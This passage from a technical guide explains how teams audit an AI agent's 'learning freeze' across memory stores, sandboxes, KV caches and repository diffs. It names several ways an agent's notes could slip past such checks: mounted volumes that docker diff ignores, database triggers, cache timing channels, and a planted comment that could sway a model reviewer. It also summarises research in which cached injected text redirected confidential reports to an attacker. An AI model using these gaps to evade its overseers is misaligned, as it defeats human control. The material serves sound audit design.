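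Valori, the memory system that Gudur built in response, rounds embeddings to a fixed precision and builds its index without random choices, so a team can hash everything in it. When Gudur moved a snapshot of 10,000 vectors from one type of processor to the other, the hash stayed the same. However, one machine had computed all the embeddings in that test. If each machine computed its own from the text, slightly different numbers could still round to different values and produce different hashes.

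With an ordinary vector store, a matching hash shows that the stored texts are unchanged, but not that a search will return the same results. The manifest should at least name the embedding model and the index settings, because changing either can change what is retrieved.

### Changes that somebody reverses

Two equal store hashes prove that the contents were the same at two moments. They prove nothing about the time in between.

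Suppose the team declares the freeze on 4 May, and a script then creates session 4 without the read-only setting. On the morning of 6 May, the agent in session 4 changes `--workers 4` to `--workers 1` in `procedures.md`. Session 5 starts an hour later, reads the file and runs the tests one at a time. That afternoon, a colleague reverts the edit. Snapshots from 5 May and 7 May have the same store hash, even though the store changed between them and a lesson passed from session 4 to session 5.

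Taking snapshots more often shortens the time in which this can happen. To rule it out, the auditor also needs a complete log of writes. Managed Agents keeps one, because every change to a memory adds a version to the store's history. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version identifies the type of change and who made it, which can be a session, a person, an API key or a service account. It also contains the time, the path and the hash of the text. In the example, the history of `procedures.md` would look like this:

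| Time | Change | Made by | Hash of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May, 16:10 | modified | session 3 | `b8d2f613` |
| 6 May, 10:05 | modified | session 4 | `07ae95c4` |
| 6 May, 14:30 | modified | a colleague | `b8d2f613` |

The first and last hashes are equal, but two versions were created after the freeze, so the claim that the store didn't change is false. An update that changes nothing adds no version, so the auditor doesn't have to filter out such updates. If the history is complete and its newest version is older than the freeze, no memory has changed since the freeze. To see whether session 5 read the altered file, the auditor can check that session's log, where reads appear as ordinary tool calls.

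The colleague's correction is in the history because the service has no separate restore function. People undo a change by writing the old text back, which adds another version.

Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for 30 days. It always keeps the recent versions of a memory that still exists, so the edits to `procedures.md` might remain visible for longer, but this exception does not cover deleted memories. Suppose an agent creates `tips.md` on day 5 of the freeze, another session reads it on day 6, and somebody deletes it on day 7. By day 40 every version may be gone, and an auditor who arrives then would find a matching store hash and no trace of a write. A team that expects a long freeze should therefore export the versions regularly, for example once a week.

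Redaction removes information sooner. A team can redact an old version of a memory to remove a password or personal data. This clears the version's text, path, size and hash but keeps the time and author of the change. An auditor can still tell that somebody changed the store, but not whether the change contained a lesson. Nobody can redact the current version of a memory, so whatever a new session would read stays visible.

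If the team has exported the history, the exported copy still contains the redacted text, which may defeat the purpose of redacting it. Keeping only a hash is safer, although anyone can test guesses against the hash of a short password. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for sensitive identifiers in audit records. Computing a keyed hash requires a secret key, so an outsider can't test guesses.

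Deleting a whole store also deletes its history. Somebody could then create a new store with the same name and the same three files, and the file hashes would match. The store's identifier would differ, which is one more reason to include it in the manifest.

Ouyang and Hou avoid these gaps by never removing anything from their log. To delete a memory, their system adds a marker that names the entry and gives the reason, and the log keeps the original entry's hash. Making a change and then reversing it therefore leaves at least two permanent entries.

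All such logs miss writes that don't reach them. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives every event. If the memory is an ordinary folder and only the harness's memory tool keeps a log, shell commands can edit `procedures.md` and later restore it without leaving a log entry.

### Who computes and keeps the hashes

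Anyone who can change both the store and the saved hash can make them match, so the agent must not have write access to the saved hash. If the auditor has reason to doubt the team as well, the team should send the auditor the 64-character store hash on the day of the freeze, because the team can't alter the auditor's copy afterward.

That settles the first hash but not the second. If the team also prepares the later export, it can send another copy of the old snapshot, which will match even if the live store has changed. The auditor should export the store directly, using an account that can read it, and compute the hash independently. With a hosted service, the auditor must still trust the provider to return the same text that it gives the agent. Managed Agents stores a SHA-256 hash for each memory, which the team can use for its own checks. An auditor who relies on those hashes instead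 of the text also trusts Anthropic to have computed them correctly.

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends checking each record every time an agent reads it, because an append-only history does not show whether someone altered a record outside the normal process. A program should store a keyed hash with each memory it writes and recompute the hash on every read. The key stays in a separate service, so someone who can edit the database but can't use the key can't produce a matching hash. AWS places this practice at the fourth of five maturity levels.

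This check helps verify a freeze by detecting forged records. A freeze also forbids new lessons that the agent writes through the normal process, but the check misses these because they get valid keyed hashes like any other memory.

The log of writes needs protection too. A common method is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed the tampering at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. In an audit of a freeze, the last entry would be the most recent write. The full system, which also groups entries into Merkle trees, detected the tampering at all ten positions.

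Neither method detects a fork, where somebody keeps two complete logs and shows each auditor a different one, because each log is consistent by itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their certificate logs and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The auditors can detect a fork only if they compare what they received, or if the team has published its hashes where both can see them.

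Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to publish hashes. Using a timestamping authority or a public log requires trusting its operator, whereas using a public blockchain requires trusting only that the chain will stay available and unaltered. In their tests, comparing logs with hashes on a blockchain revealed every fork. At the prices they assume, publishing 1,000 hashes on one of the cheaper networks costs $2.30, so a team could publish a hash of its agent's memory store every day for less than a dollar a year. They recommend using a blockchain mainly for organisations that can't agree on a neutral third party. For an internal audit, they consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

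### A test of hash-chained records

Protecting a log from tampering is of little use if the log omits the events that matter. Shah and Kathrotia tested how much depends on which events a harness records. They wrote a program that adds a hash-chained record at each of eight points where a harness moves state, including memory writes, consolidation and actions. They then used 240 multi-step runs, half of them ordinary and half containing a deliberate fault from one of six groups of 20. In one group, consolidation removed the limits on how a memory could be used. In another, the harness restored the files after an aborted attempt but left old state on the server that ran the model.

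The table compares their records with a log of tool calls alone and with a standard format for tracing agents.

| What the harness recorded | Faults detected | Ordinary runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard agent traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All eight points, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
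| All eight points, full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full records revealed 118 of the 120 faults, while the tool-call log revealed 20. The improvement came from recording more of what the harness does, not from the hash chain, which protects a log equally well however much it records. The most useful fields for a freeze are probably those that link each piece of text to its sources, because they can show whether a new memory came from a session after the freeze. Without these fields, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

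Making the records took little time and storage. Across 20,000 calls, the median time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight points. Summarising the context took longer, at 81.6 microseconds, because the program compared the text before and after. A memory write took 15.2 microseconds and produced a 504-byte record. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 of them would need about half a megabyte. These times exclude any checks that need a model call, which would be far slower.

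The detection rates are weaker evidence about real use, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults. They chose faults that occur at the points they had decided to record, and a log of tool calls doesn't cover most of those points. It seems fair to conclude that tool-call logs miss these six kinds of fault and that nobody yet knows how common they are in practice. Finding no false alarms in 120 ordinary runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, even if those runs were typical.

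Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their system still needs testing on live agents. They also leave open the case of an agent that passes information through a channel the harness does not log. None of the six groups contained an agent that left a lesson in a repository for a later session to find.

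## Does a new session start clean?

Even if the memory store has not changed, a new session may inherit other state from the previous one. Session isolation means giving each session its own copy of everything that session can change. It has four layers: the context, the sandbox, the memory namespace and the state on the server that runs the model. Each layer can fail separately, so an agent may start with an empty context in a sandbox that still contains old files.

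### An empty context

A new session in Claude Managed Agents starts with a fresh context by default, but the old conversation still exists. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the service keeps each session's log outside both the context and the sandbox so that a new harness can load it after a crash and continue. If someone sends the next task to session 4 instead of creating session 5, the agent still has the discovery about `--serial` in its history, so the team has to create a new session for each task.

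A new session's context may not be empty either. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, developers can supply up to 50 opening events when they create a session, and an event could contain a summary of the previous session. The response to the creation request omits these events, so the team has to look them up in the session's event list.

### A new sandbox

Suppose the team runs its own sandboxes and, to save time, starts every session in the same container. In session 4, the agent writes `--serial` into a settings file in its home directory. In session 5, the agent starts with an empty context and runs the tests as usual. They pass because the test program reads that file.

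Other leftovers can have similar effects. A browser profile keeps cookies, logins and form entries. A package cache, which stores downloaded software, is harmless if a program fills it from a fixed list before the agent starts. But if the agent can write to it, the agent may alter a library in session 4 and install the altered version in session 5.

According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, Managed Agents gives each session a fresh Linux container, and sessions share no files even if they use the same environment (the service's name for a sandbox configuration). Anthropic previously described installed packages as cached across sessions with the same environment, but the current guide doesn't mention this.

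AgentCore Runtime, the AWS service that runs agents, gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and files. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes its life cycle:

1. The developer's application makes up a session ID and sends it with the first request. AWS then creates a microVM for that ID.
2. AWS sends later requests with the same ID to the same microVM.
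3. AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total, unless the developer has changed these limits. The application can also stop it earlier.
4. If the application uses the old ID again, AWS creates a new microVM, and the session continues under that ID.

Whether session 5 starts clean therefore depends on the ID. AWS advises developers to generate a unique ID "for each user or conversation". An application that uses one ID per user follows this advice, but if a user's second task arrives ten minutes after the first, the first task's files are still there when it runs.

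Some storage also outlasts the microVM. AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* describes a directory called session storage, which AWS restores whenever a session resumes. Developers can connect their own shared file systems too, using Amazon EFS or S3 Files. The table shows when a file from session 4 would still be there.

| Where the agent saved the file | Same ID, microVM still running | Same ID, new microVM | New ID |
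|---|---|---|---|
| The microVM's own disk | yes | no | no |
| Session storage | yes | yes, unless 14 days pass without a request or the team updates the runtime version | no |
| Shared file system | yes | yes | yes |

Making a file in session storage read-only with `chmod` does not protect it. The system stores the setting but doesn't enforce it, because the agent is the only user in the microVM. For a shared EFS or S3 file system, the team can withhold write permission from the agent's role, and the agent can't undo that from inside the microVM.

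AgentCore can also run agents on ordinary cloud servers in the customer's own account. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* notes that the security model for these servers differs from the microVM's. InfoQ (2026) gives an example of several specialised agents sharing a directory of code, tests and documentation. A team that moves its agent to these servers can't assume that every session still starts with an empty disk.

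### A separate memory namespace

If sessions share a writable namespace, each session can read what earlier ones saved. AWS warns against using shared namespaces by default, because one affected session can then read or overwrite someone else's context. AWS adds that in a system with no partitions, nobody can distinguish cross-session contamination from normal operation.

In AgentCore Memory, each user or each session can have its own namespace. A per-user namespace carries lessons from one of that user's sessions to the next, which a freeze is meant to prevent. The team could instead let the agent read the frozen namespace and write only to a new one for each session. The agent can then take notes during a long task, and the freeze holds as long as no later session reads those notes and no consolidation process merges them into the frozen records.

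### The KV cache

The server that runs the model can keep state too. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, and it uses them whenever it processes a later token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the calculation in one part of the model is

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}$$

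Here $q$ is a list of numbers computed from the current token, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ determines how much token $i$ contributes to the output. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that recomputing all the keys and values for a long prompt would be slow and expensive, so servers store them in a KV cache.

The formula uses the earlier tokens' keys and values, not their text. If a program deletes a sentence from the transcript but leaves its keys and values in the cache, the sentence can still affect what the model does.

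Shah and Kathrotia list this as one way a harness can fail to restore an earlier state. Their evidence comes from Zhang and Yang's *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), a test of seven open-weight models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. In the scenario, an agent must deliver a confidential report, and its instructions name `finance-desk` as the approved recipient. The agent then explores a tentative line of work, called a branch, where it reads text naming `red-canary`, a recipient controlled by an attacker. The application rejects the branch, deletes it from the transcript and tells the agent to choose a recipient.

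Zhang and Yang tested three sources for the attacker's text (a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message) and three wordings that differed in forcefulness. This gave nine cases for each model, or 63 in total, and they ran every case in four ways.

| Run | What the cache held before the final request | What the final request contained | Reports sent to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache kept | instructions, task and rejected branch | the order to choose a recipient | 25 of 63 |
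| Cache rebuilt | instructions and task | the order to choose a recipient | 0 of 63 |
| Cold start | nothing | instructions, task and the order | 0 of 63 |
| Branch left in the text | nothing | instructions, task, rejected branch and the order | 25 of 63 |

The first two runs had the same final request, token for token, so only the cache can explain the difference. Keeping the branch in the cache had the same effect in every case as leaving it in the text. Zhang and Yang then replaced only the attacker's name in the cached branch with the same number of neutral tokens. None of the 25 reports went to the attacker after this change, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause.

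Rebuilding worked in every case because it removed the only difference from a cold start. Let $T$ be the transcript after the deletion, $\kappa(T)$ the cache that the server computes from $T$ alone, and $f(K, x)$ the model's decision given a cache $K$ and a final request $x$. Rebuilding sets $K = \kappa(T)$, so the decision becomes

$$f(K, x) = f(\kappa(T), x)$$

which is the decision after a cold start. The models chose the approved recipient in all 63 cold starts, so they also did so in all 63 rebuilt cases. If a model had chosen the attacker from the clean transcript, rebuilding the cache would not have helped.

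Two repairs that need less computation also worked in all 36 cases on the four models that had shown the problem. One cut the cache back to its length before the branch, which is enough because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't depend on later ones. The other restored a copy of the cache saved before the branch. Telling the model to ignore rejected content only reduced failures from 25 to 14 of 45 cases across five models.

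The 25 failures in 63 cases are not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The cases are all variations on one scenario, and two small models, Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B, each failed all nine of their cases, accounting for 18 of the 25 failures. Three models never failed. But the effect extends beyond choosing a recipient. In a wider test that added payments, emails, file deletions and uploads of credentials, the cache alone changed 128 of 180 decisions by the four susceptible models.

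The study also affects the earlier proof that no carry-over implies unchanged behaviour, because that proof treated the text of the context as the model's only input. A cache that holds deleted text is a second input, so an auditor has to count it as a way for information to reach a later session.

### Prefix caching and separate sessions

Most caching on model servers is prefix caching, which is safer. The server reuses keys and values only if a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Fireworks and OpenAI all describe their caches this way.

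If sessions 4 and 5 begin with the same system prompt and three memory files, the server can reuse the keys and values it computed for that text, which are the same ones it would otherwise compute again. It has to compute new ones from the first token that differs. The discovery about `--serial` therefore cannot enter session 5 through this cache unless its text is already in session 5's prompt.

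Prefix caching makes a reply start sooner, and *CacheProbe* describes how an attacker can use the delay to work out which prompts are in a cache. In principle, an agent could leave itself a message by sending a prompt in one session and timing the reply to the same prompt in the next. It would need to call the model's API itself. This would break the strict claim that nothing carries over between sessions, but it is an awkward way to pass on a test flag.

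The failures Zhang and Yang found occur only when a harness or server keeps a session's cache and adds each new message to it without comparing the whole text. The standard way to reuse a cache in Hugging Face's Transformers library does this. The widely used servers vLLM and SGLang match the text of each request, so they are not affected. Zhang and Yang list commercial providers' hidden caches as unknown.

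Their experiments also stayed within one session, where a freeze allows the agent to learn, and did not test whether a cache can carry a lesson from one session to another. It presumably could if a harness gave session 5 the cache from session 4, for instance because it stored caches by user instead of by session. Some designs reuse caches across sessions on purpose. *KV-LTM* (2026) keeps the KV caches of past sessions as a personal assistant's long-term memory. Before using a cache, it checks the session's text against a stored hash, and it can rebuild a missing or invalid cache from that text. Such caches are a memory store, so a freeze has to cover them.

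### Checks before the first step

A team can check all four layers before the agent starts work. In Managed Agents, creating a session without opening events starts preparing the sandbox but gives the agent nothing to do. The team can then inspect the session and send the task only if everything matches the list from the day of the freeze. If the creation request includes opening events, the agent starts before the team can check.

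| Item | What to record | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting context | The agent's full configuration and any opening events | The configuration has changed, or there is an event that nobody expected |
| Sandbox image | The image's content hash, and whether the sandbox is new | The hash differs, or the sandbox existed before this session |
| Mounts | Each connected file system, its path and whether the agent can write to it | A file system is missing from the list or has become writable |
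| Session and cache | The session ID and the cache ID, or a note that the provider hides the cache | An earlier session used either ID |
| Attached stores | Each store's identifier and access setting | Any difference from the list |

The recorded values should come from the running session, because the agent may not get what was requested. Tensorlake, which supplies sandboxes for Managed Agents, reports whether it created a sandbox, attached to a running one or resumed a stopped one. An attached or resumed sandbox keeps its old files and its old image, even if the request named a different image. A script that logged only the requested image would then record the wrong one.

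Version numbers can be misleading in the same way. A Managed Agents session uses the newest version of an agent unless the developer specifies one. Developers can also replace the system prompt, model, tools or skills for a single session without changing the version number. The reply to the creation request contains the resulting configuration, which the team should compare with its manifest. Environments have no version numbers, and Anthropic advises developers who change them often to keep their own record.

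In AgentCore, the team can run a shell command inside a session without involving the model. The command has access to the same files as the agent, so the team can use it to list the mounts and look for files left over from earlier sessions. Even if the list is correct, the files on a mount may have changed, so the team also needs to compare their contents at the start of each session.

The cache is the hardest item to check. A team that runs its own model server can record the cache's identifier. If a provider hides the identifier, Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness log that it is hidden and, after a rollback, resend the whole prompt without using any state on the server. Another option is to begin the prompt with a unique piece of text so that no stored prefix can match it. The manifest should list that text with the prompt's other variable parts.

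### Two isolated sessions, one repository

Cloud providers designed session isolation mainly to protect customers from one another. AWS, for example, presents it as a way to stop one user's agent from reaching another user's data. But a learning freeze has to separate two sessions of the same agent. That agent usually works for the same people on the same project in both sessions, so it has permission to use the same services.

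Sharing between such sessions is often the purpose of the system. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026) advertises that several sessions of the same agent can work on one dataset, with one session producing files that another uses. Each session still has its own microVM, which AWS destroys as promised.

Restricting the network limits these routes but may leave more open than a team expects. In Managed Agents, a developer can limit a sandbox to a list of approved hosts. A separate setting that lets the agent install software also opens GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where an agent with suitable credentials could leave text for a later session. If the list is empty and that setting is off, the sandbox can't reach any outside host, but the repositories attached to the session stay available. Anthropic connects them so that the agent can upload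 its changes without handling the password.

The agent can therefore still pass on `--serial` through the repository's test script. Session 5 can pass every check in the table and then download the altered script with the rest of the code.

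## How do you compare an agent's state from one session to the next?

To find a lesson that session 4 left in the repository, the team has to compare snapshots of everything session 5 can read, not just the memory store. A diff lists the differences between two snapshots, and the carry-over it can reveal depends on when the team took them.

### Start to end, or start to start

Comparing the agent's state at the start and end of session 4 shows what changed while it was working. If only the agent could write to the places that changed, it made those changes. Comparing the start of session 4 with the start of session 5 shows what is different for the later session, whoever changed it. A freeze audit needs this second comparison because what carries over depends on what session 5 can read.

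Each comparison can show changes that the other misses.

| What happens | Start to end of session 4 | Start of session 4 to start of session 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves `--serial` in its home directory, and the service then destroys the sandbox | shown | not shown |
| The agent adds `--serial` to the repository's README file | shown | shown |
| Overnight, a second agent copies the tip from a ticket into a shared file | not shown | shown |
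| Overnight, a colleague merges unrelated code | not shown | shown |

Keeping only the changes that both comparisons show removes the colleague's code, but it also removes the second agent's note, which contains a lesson from session 4. The start-to-end diff helps trace a change to its source, but it can't rule a change out.

The baseline should stay the same throughout the freeze. If the team compares each session only with the one before, the README line shows up as a change only once, between sessions 4 and 5. By session 9, the line is in the snapshots for both sessions 8 and 9, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Comparing session 9 with session 4, the first session after the freeze began, does.

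A snapshot from the start of session 5 also misses anything added later. If session 4 is still running, it can add a line that session 5 reads an hour afterward. The team can avoid this by running one session at a time, but other people and agents may still change shared files during a session. A log of what the agent reads would cover those changes.

### File diffs and mounted volumes

A file diff compares two sets of folders and lists every path that is new, missing or changed. Comparing hashes makes this quick, as it does for a memory store.

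Docker, a widely used program for running containers, has a command called `docker container diff` that lists the files and directories added, deleted or changed since the container was created. A team can therefore use it to compare the start and end of a session if they create the container for that session.

`docker diff` doesn't report changes in mounted volumes. Docker's *Storage* explains that a container normally keeps new files in a writable layer on top of a read-only image. A volume is separate storage on the host machine that appears inside the container as an ordinary directory. The code behind the command, in Docker's *image_changes.go*, compares only the writable layer with the image below it. Saving the container as a new image doesn't capture changes in mounted volumes either, because Docker leaves their data out of the image.

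This is a serious gap for a freeze. Docker deletes the writable layer when it removes the container, but a volume keeps its data. If every session gets a new container and the same volume, the diff lists only changes that later sessions cannot read. An agent could fill the volume with notes for later sessions, and none of them would appear in the diff.

The team therefore has to compare each volume separately, and it should do the same for bind mounts, which give the container access to an existing directory on the host. Programs outside the container can change files in that directory while the agent is working, so even a diff between the start and end of a session may include changes the agent didn't make.

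Podman, a similar program, can compare a container or image with a second one that the user names. The team could save an image at the start of each session and compare each image with the next, but it would have to compare the volumes separately. File diffs also don't cover running processes. A server started in one session may hold information in its working memory without saving it to a file.

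### Database and repository diffs

A database may keep thousands of records in one file, so a file diff shows only that something in it has changed. A database diff compares the records themselves.

SQLite, a database system that programs can embed, provides a tool called `sqldiff` that writes the commands needed to turn an old database into a new one. By default, it pairs rows that have the same row number in tables of the same name. The commands update paired rows whose contents differ, delete rows found only in the old database, and insert rows found only in the new one.

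If a program rebuilds a table and renumbers its rows, this method can report many differences even though the contents are the same. The tool can instead pair rows by primary key, the field that identifies each record, but it may then miss differences in rows where that field is empty.

`sqldiff` doesn't show changes to triggers, which are commands that the database runs automatically when data changes, or to views, which are saved queries. Suppose the team's test jobs are in a database, and the agent adds a trigger that puts `--serial` into every new job. The existing rows don't change, so an ordinary run of `sqldiff` finds nothing. The auditor also has to compare `sqlite_schema`, the table where SQLite keeps trigger and view definitions.

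For a repository, most teams use Git, which can compare two saved versions of a project's files, or a saved version with the files currently in the folder. Its usual diff covers only tracked files, so it leaves out new files that nobody has added to the repository yet.

It also leaves out files that the team has told Git to ignore. These typically include logs, caches and personal settings, any of which could retain something the agent learned. `git status --ignored` lists these files but doesn't show what has changed inside them. Git diffs also don't cover databases stored outside the repository.

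### What a Git diff can miss

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested how much of an agent's progress each kind of saved state preserves. They wanted to know whether a failed coding agent's successor should start from scratch or from partway through the failed run. The successor received the saved machine state but an empty context, much as session 5 does. Anything that helps such a successor can also carry over between sessions.

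One experiment used a task in which the agent's progress was stored in an SQLite database outside the repository. Partway through, the researchers took a full snapshot of the sandbox, including its files and running state. New agents, each with a budget of 200,000 tokens, then started from one of three states.

| Starting state | Earlier code changes | Earlier database | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
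| Clean restart | no | no | 0 of 5 |
| Git diff restored | yes | no | 0 of 5 |
| Full snapshot restored | yes | yes | 4 of 5 |

The successful runs used only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the failed run from a full snapshot, the database was present, but the agent missed a remaining step and declared the task complete.

An auditor who reads only Git diffs could not tell the last two starting states apart, because the repository has the same changes in both. Yet the agents succeeded in four of five runs from one state and in none from the other. In the running example, `--serial` could likewise be stored in a local database that the test program reads, and the Git diff would show only the bug fix.

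On another task, `extract-elf`, agents that started from a restored Git diff, or from a replay of the earlier commands, succeeded on all four attempts. Most of the useful progress was in the changed files. A Git-only audit can therefore work when the repository contains all the state that matters, but an auditor would need to check the rest of the machine to know whether it does. The replay results also show that a saved command history can carry progress into a later session that can read and run it.

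These experiments are small. If the starting state had made no difference, all four successes would still have fallen on one side of the comparison between Git diffs and full snapshots about 5% of the time by chance. Graviet and Shah also designed the database task so that the database would matter. The result therefore shows that a Git diff can miss state that decides the outcome, but not how often it does so in ordinary work. They used only one fairly cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

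Graviet works at Daytona, which sells the sandboxes they used, but their main result did not favour its snapshots. Across five other tasks, starting afresh solved 17 of 25 attempts, while continuing from snapshots solved 6 of 25 with the same total token budget. One reason was that when a snapshot's files contained a plausible but wrong solution, the next agent often kept building on it. An agent's work can therefore influence a later session even if it contains no advice.

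The new agents also didn't know what their predecessors had learned. In one case, an agent that continued from a snapshot used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000 over 11. The machine had kept the earlier agent's results but not its knowledge, such as how to run the tests. An agent that writes such knowledge into a README passes it on to the next agent.

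### Local and remote state in Planarian

Even a full sandbox snapshot doesn't include the online services that an agent uses. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves statepoints, which are restorable versions of the agent's environment. Each one covers the files and processes in the sandbox and the agent's changes to remote services.

Most services don't let an agent copy their data or restore it to an earlier state, so Planarian places a program called a proxy between the agent and the service. The current version supports databases and handles each change to a database in four steps.

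1. The proxy checks whether it knows how to undo the request. If not, it rejects the request.
2. It saves the rows that the request is about to change.
3. It carries out the request and records which rows were affected.
4. It adds an undo action to a log.

The database work in steps 2 and 3 happens as a single transaction, so either all of it takes effect or none does.

To take a statepoint, Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then pauses the sandbox, saves its processes and files, and records the current position in the proxy's log. To return to that statepoint, it undoes the remote changes made since then in reverse order and restores the sandbox.

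An auditor could compare the files in two statepoints and read the log entries between them. This works well for a start-to-end comparison, because it shows what the agent changed both locally and in the database. It works less well for a start-to-start comparison, because the remote part of a statepoint is a position in a log of the agent's own requests, which doesn't include other people's changes. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent can read, but in a shared ticket system other people do so every day. For such a service, the team would need to export the data itself before each session.

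Planarian is fast enough to use often. On nine system-administration tasks, taking a statepoint after every tool call added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for full copies. On 16 software-configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59% for full copies. With a remote database included, it added 3% on 50 tasks. Planarian saves only what has changed and does much of this while the agent waits for the model to reply.

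Guo and colleagues also let agents return to earlier statepoints while playing games. Within 100 steps, these agents scored 15 times as much in Mario as agents without this ability, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of the gain may have come from how snapshots affected the games' timing, since agents that took snapshots but couldn't go back also did better than agents that took none.

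Each statepoint in Planarian has a written description and a record of what happened in earlier attempts from that point. Planarian gives these notes to the agent when it returns to that point, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake. Restoring the environment therefore doesn't erase what the agent has learnt, and a freeze has to cover the notes too if later sessions can read them.

### The README line

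Suppose the team keeps its repository folder on a volume that both sessions use. It compares the folder at the start of session 4 with the same folder at the start of session 5, and nobody else has edited it in between. The team finds these changes:

| Change | Would a file diff show it? | Would a Git diff show it? | What could session 5 learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug fix in `orders.py` | yes | yes | how the corrected code works |
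| A test log, which Git ignores | yes | no | that the tests passed once the agent added `--serial` |
| New timestamps on 40 files with unchanged contents | only if it compares timestamps | no | almost nothing |
| A new line in `README.md`, "Run the tests with `--serial`" | yes | yes | which flag to use |

`docker container diff` would show none of these changes, because the folder is on a volume.

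Strictly speaking, the bug fix is also carry-over, because session 4 produced it and session 5 can read it. If an agent's work lasts, the claim that nothing carries over will nearly always be false. A team that wants bugs fixed has to accept that some work carries over and check the changes for lessons. Here, work is whatever the task required, and a lesson is information that could change how the agent approaches another task.

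The README line could be either. Perhaps the ticket asked the agent to document the test command, and the agent found the flag in the test program's manual. Or perhaps nobody asked for documentation, and the agent wrote down what it had discovered by trial and error. Both cases produce the same diff, and no improvement to the diff program could separate them, because they differ only in how the line came about.

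The ticket and the session's transcript can help show whether the line is documentation or a lesson, because they record what somebody asked for and where the flag first appeared. But the line may be both, for instance if the ticket asked for instructions and the agent supplied its own discovery. The line will be useful to human newcomers and to the agent in session 5, and it will affect the agent's next test run in the same way regardless of why the agent wrote it.

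### Sorting changes into work and lessons

Simple rules can do part of the sorting. A program can discard changes that affect only timestamps and flag any change to a README, a script or a settings file. It can also search for terms from the transcript, such as `--serial`. These rules take little compute and give consistent results, but they also repeat their mistakes. A search for `--serial` misses the same instruction written as "run the tests one at a time", and a rule that skips logs misses the successful command in the test log.

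Filtering rules borrowed from other software tools can be unsuitable for a freeze audit. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, note that some bug-tracing programs automatically filter out changes to comments and spacing. This makes sense for bugs because comments don't affect how a program runs, but a coding agent reads comments, so the audit has to include changes to them.

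People can judge meaning and purpose, but they also make mistakes. Herbold and colleagues studied 3,498 bug-fixing commits (saved sets of changes) in 28 Java projects. Four people independently labelled each changed line as part of the fix or as something else, such as a test, documentation or an unrelated improvement. A label counted as agreed if at least three chose it.

The labellers actively disagreed on about 11% of lines and mislabelled about 7.9% by accident. At that rate, a single reviewer would mislabel about 16 lines in a 200-line diff, and missing one line is enough to let `--serial` carry over into session 5. Using four reviewers catches many accidental errors but takes four times the work, and it helps less with lines that are hard to classify. In production code, the labellers reached no agreement on 14.3% of lines, mostly over whether a change belonged to the fix.

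The study also found that only 17% to 32% of the changes in these commits corrected the bug. Many of the others were to tests and documentation. A team that treated every change outside the fix as suspicious would therefore flag most of an ordinary commit.

Sorting work from lessons is a different task, so its error rates may be higher or lower. It seems harder than recognising a fix, because a reviewer has to judge where information came from and how a future agent might use it. But an agent's transcript often contains more evidence about its reasons than a human programmer leaves behind.

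A language model can read the diff together with the ticket and the whole transcript, which few people would have the patience to do after every session. But its answers may vary from run to run, and the text under review becomes part of its context, so a comment such as "routine documentation, no review needed" could influence its answer. If the reviewer is the same model as the agent, it may also judge the README line to be a normal part of the job, as the agent did.

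Even an accurate model will raise many false alarms if lessons are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changed lines contain a lesson, and the model flags 90% of the lessons and 5% of the other lines. It finds nine lessons, misses one and wrongly flags about 50 lines. Only about 15% of its flags are correct, so a person still has to check the flagged lines, and that check won't catch the lesson the model missed.

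The team can estimate these rates for its own reviewers by planting known lessons in old diffs and counting how many the reviewers find. Herbold and colleagues point out that bugs planted for research may not resemble real ones. Planted lessons could similarly be easier to spot than those an agent leaves as it works, so the team should include some that never mention the flag, such as a test script that now starts one process instead of four.

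## Does an unchanged store mean unchanged behaviour?

The agent may behave differently in session 5 even if every memory matches its hash and the team finds no lesson in any diff. A large memory store doesn't fit in the context, so a retrieval system picks the memories that seem most useful for the current task. Some retrieval systems change their rankings over time, even when nobody edits the text.

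### Reading a memory can change its rank

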